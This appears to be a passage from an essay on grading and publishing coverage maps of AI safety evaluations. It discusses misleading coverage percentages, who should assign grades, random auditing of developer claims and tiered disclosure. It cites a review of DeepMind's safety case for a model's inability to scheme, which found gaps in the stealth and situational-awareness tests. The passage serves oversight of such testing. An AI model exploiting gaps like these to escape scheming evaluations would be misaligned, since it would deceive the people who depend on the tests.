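Grades and percentages can suggest more precision than the tests support. Arab and colleagues report that their method achieves 100% coverage of the "parameter space" for a car's emergency manoeuvres. They ran 1,880 simulations that varied speed, time to collision and road friction, so the figure describes the ranges and divisions they chose for those factors, not everything that can happen at a junction. *AgentAssay* (2026) combines five kinds of coverage for AI agents into one number by multiplying them and taking the fifth root. This penalises a weak spot more than an ordinary average would, but an agent with full coverage on four measures and 10% on the fifth still scores 63%. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for driving simulations, also merges coverage of single factors and of pairs into one score. A map's publishers can avoid this by giving the number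 of runs and controls in each cell and leaving out any total, though journalists and competitors will probably calculate one anyway.

Finally, readers may ignore the grades, as most mariners in the IHO's questionnaire did with the electronic ZOC display. Developers could make the grades matter anyway by tying them to decisions. For instance, a developer could commit to treating a model as dangerous in every high-harm cell that evaluators have not at least searched strongly.

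### Who would grade, and who would see the map

Developers have the fullest access to their models and know the most about their own tests, but they also benefit from good grades. Outside evaluators are more independent, but they can check a grade only if the developer has defined what it was testing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities needed to scheme against people, including a basic level of situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances). The reviewers found that Google DeepMind had never explicitly defined that basic level, so outsiders could not check whether the tests covered it. Several tests also overlapped, and at least one had more to do with persuasion than with the stealth it was supposed to measure.

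It would be sensible for the developer to supply the facts about each test and for an outside body, such as AISI, to assign the grades under published rules. The outside body would not have to repeat every test. If a developer had exaggerated its testing in a fifth of its cells, rechecking 14 cells chosen at random would give about a 96% chance of catching at least one exaggerated cell. This works only if the outside body has enough access to rerun the tests.

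Developers could limit what attackers learn by publishing different amounts of detail for different readers. The public could see the factors, grades, dates and model versions. Regulators and approved evaluators could also see the tasks, the prompts and how close the model came to succeeding. The EU's Code already separates what regulators see from what the public sees. Where even a grade would be too useful to attackers, the developer could show it to the regulator and mark the public cell "withheld" instead of leaving it blank, so that readers could tell a secret result from a test that nobody ran.
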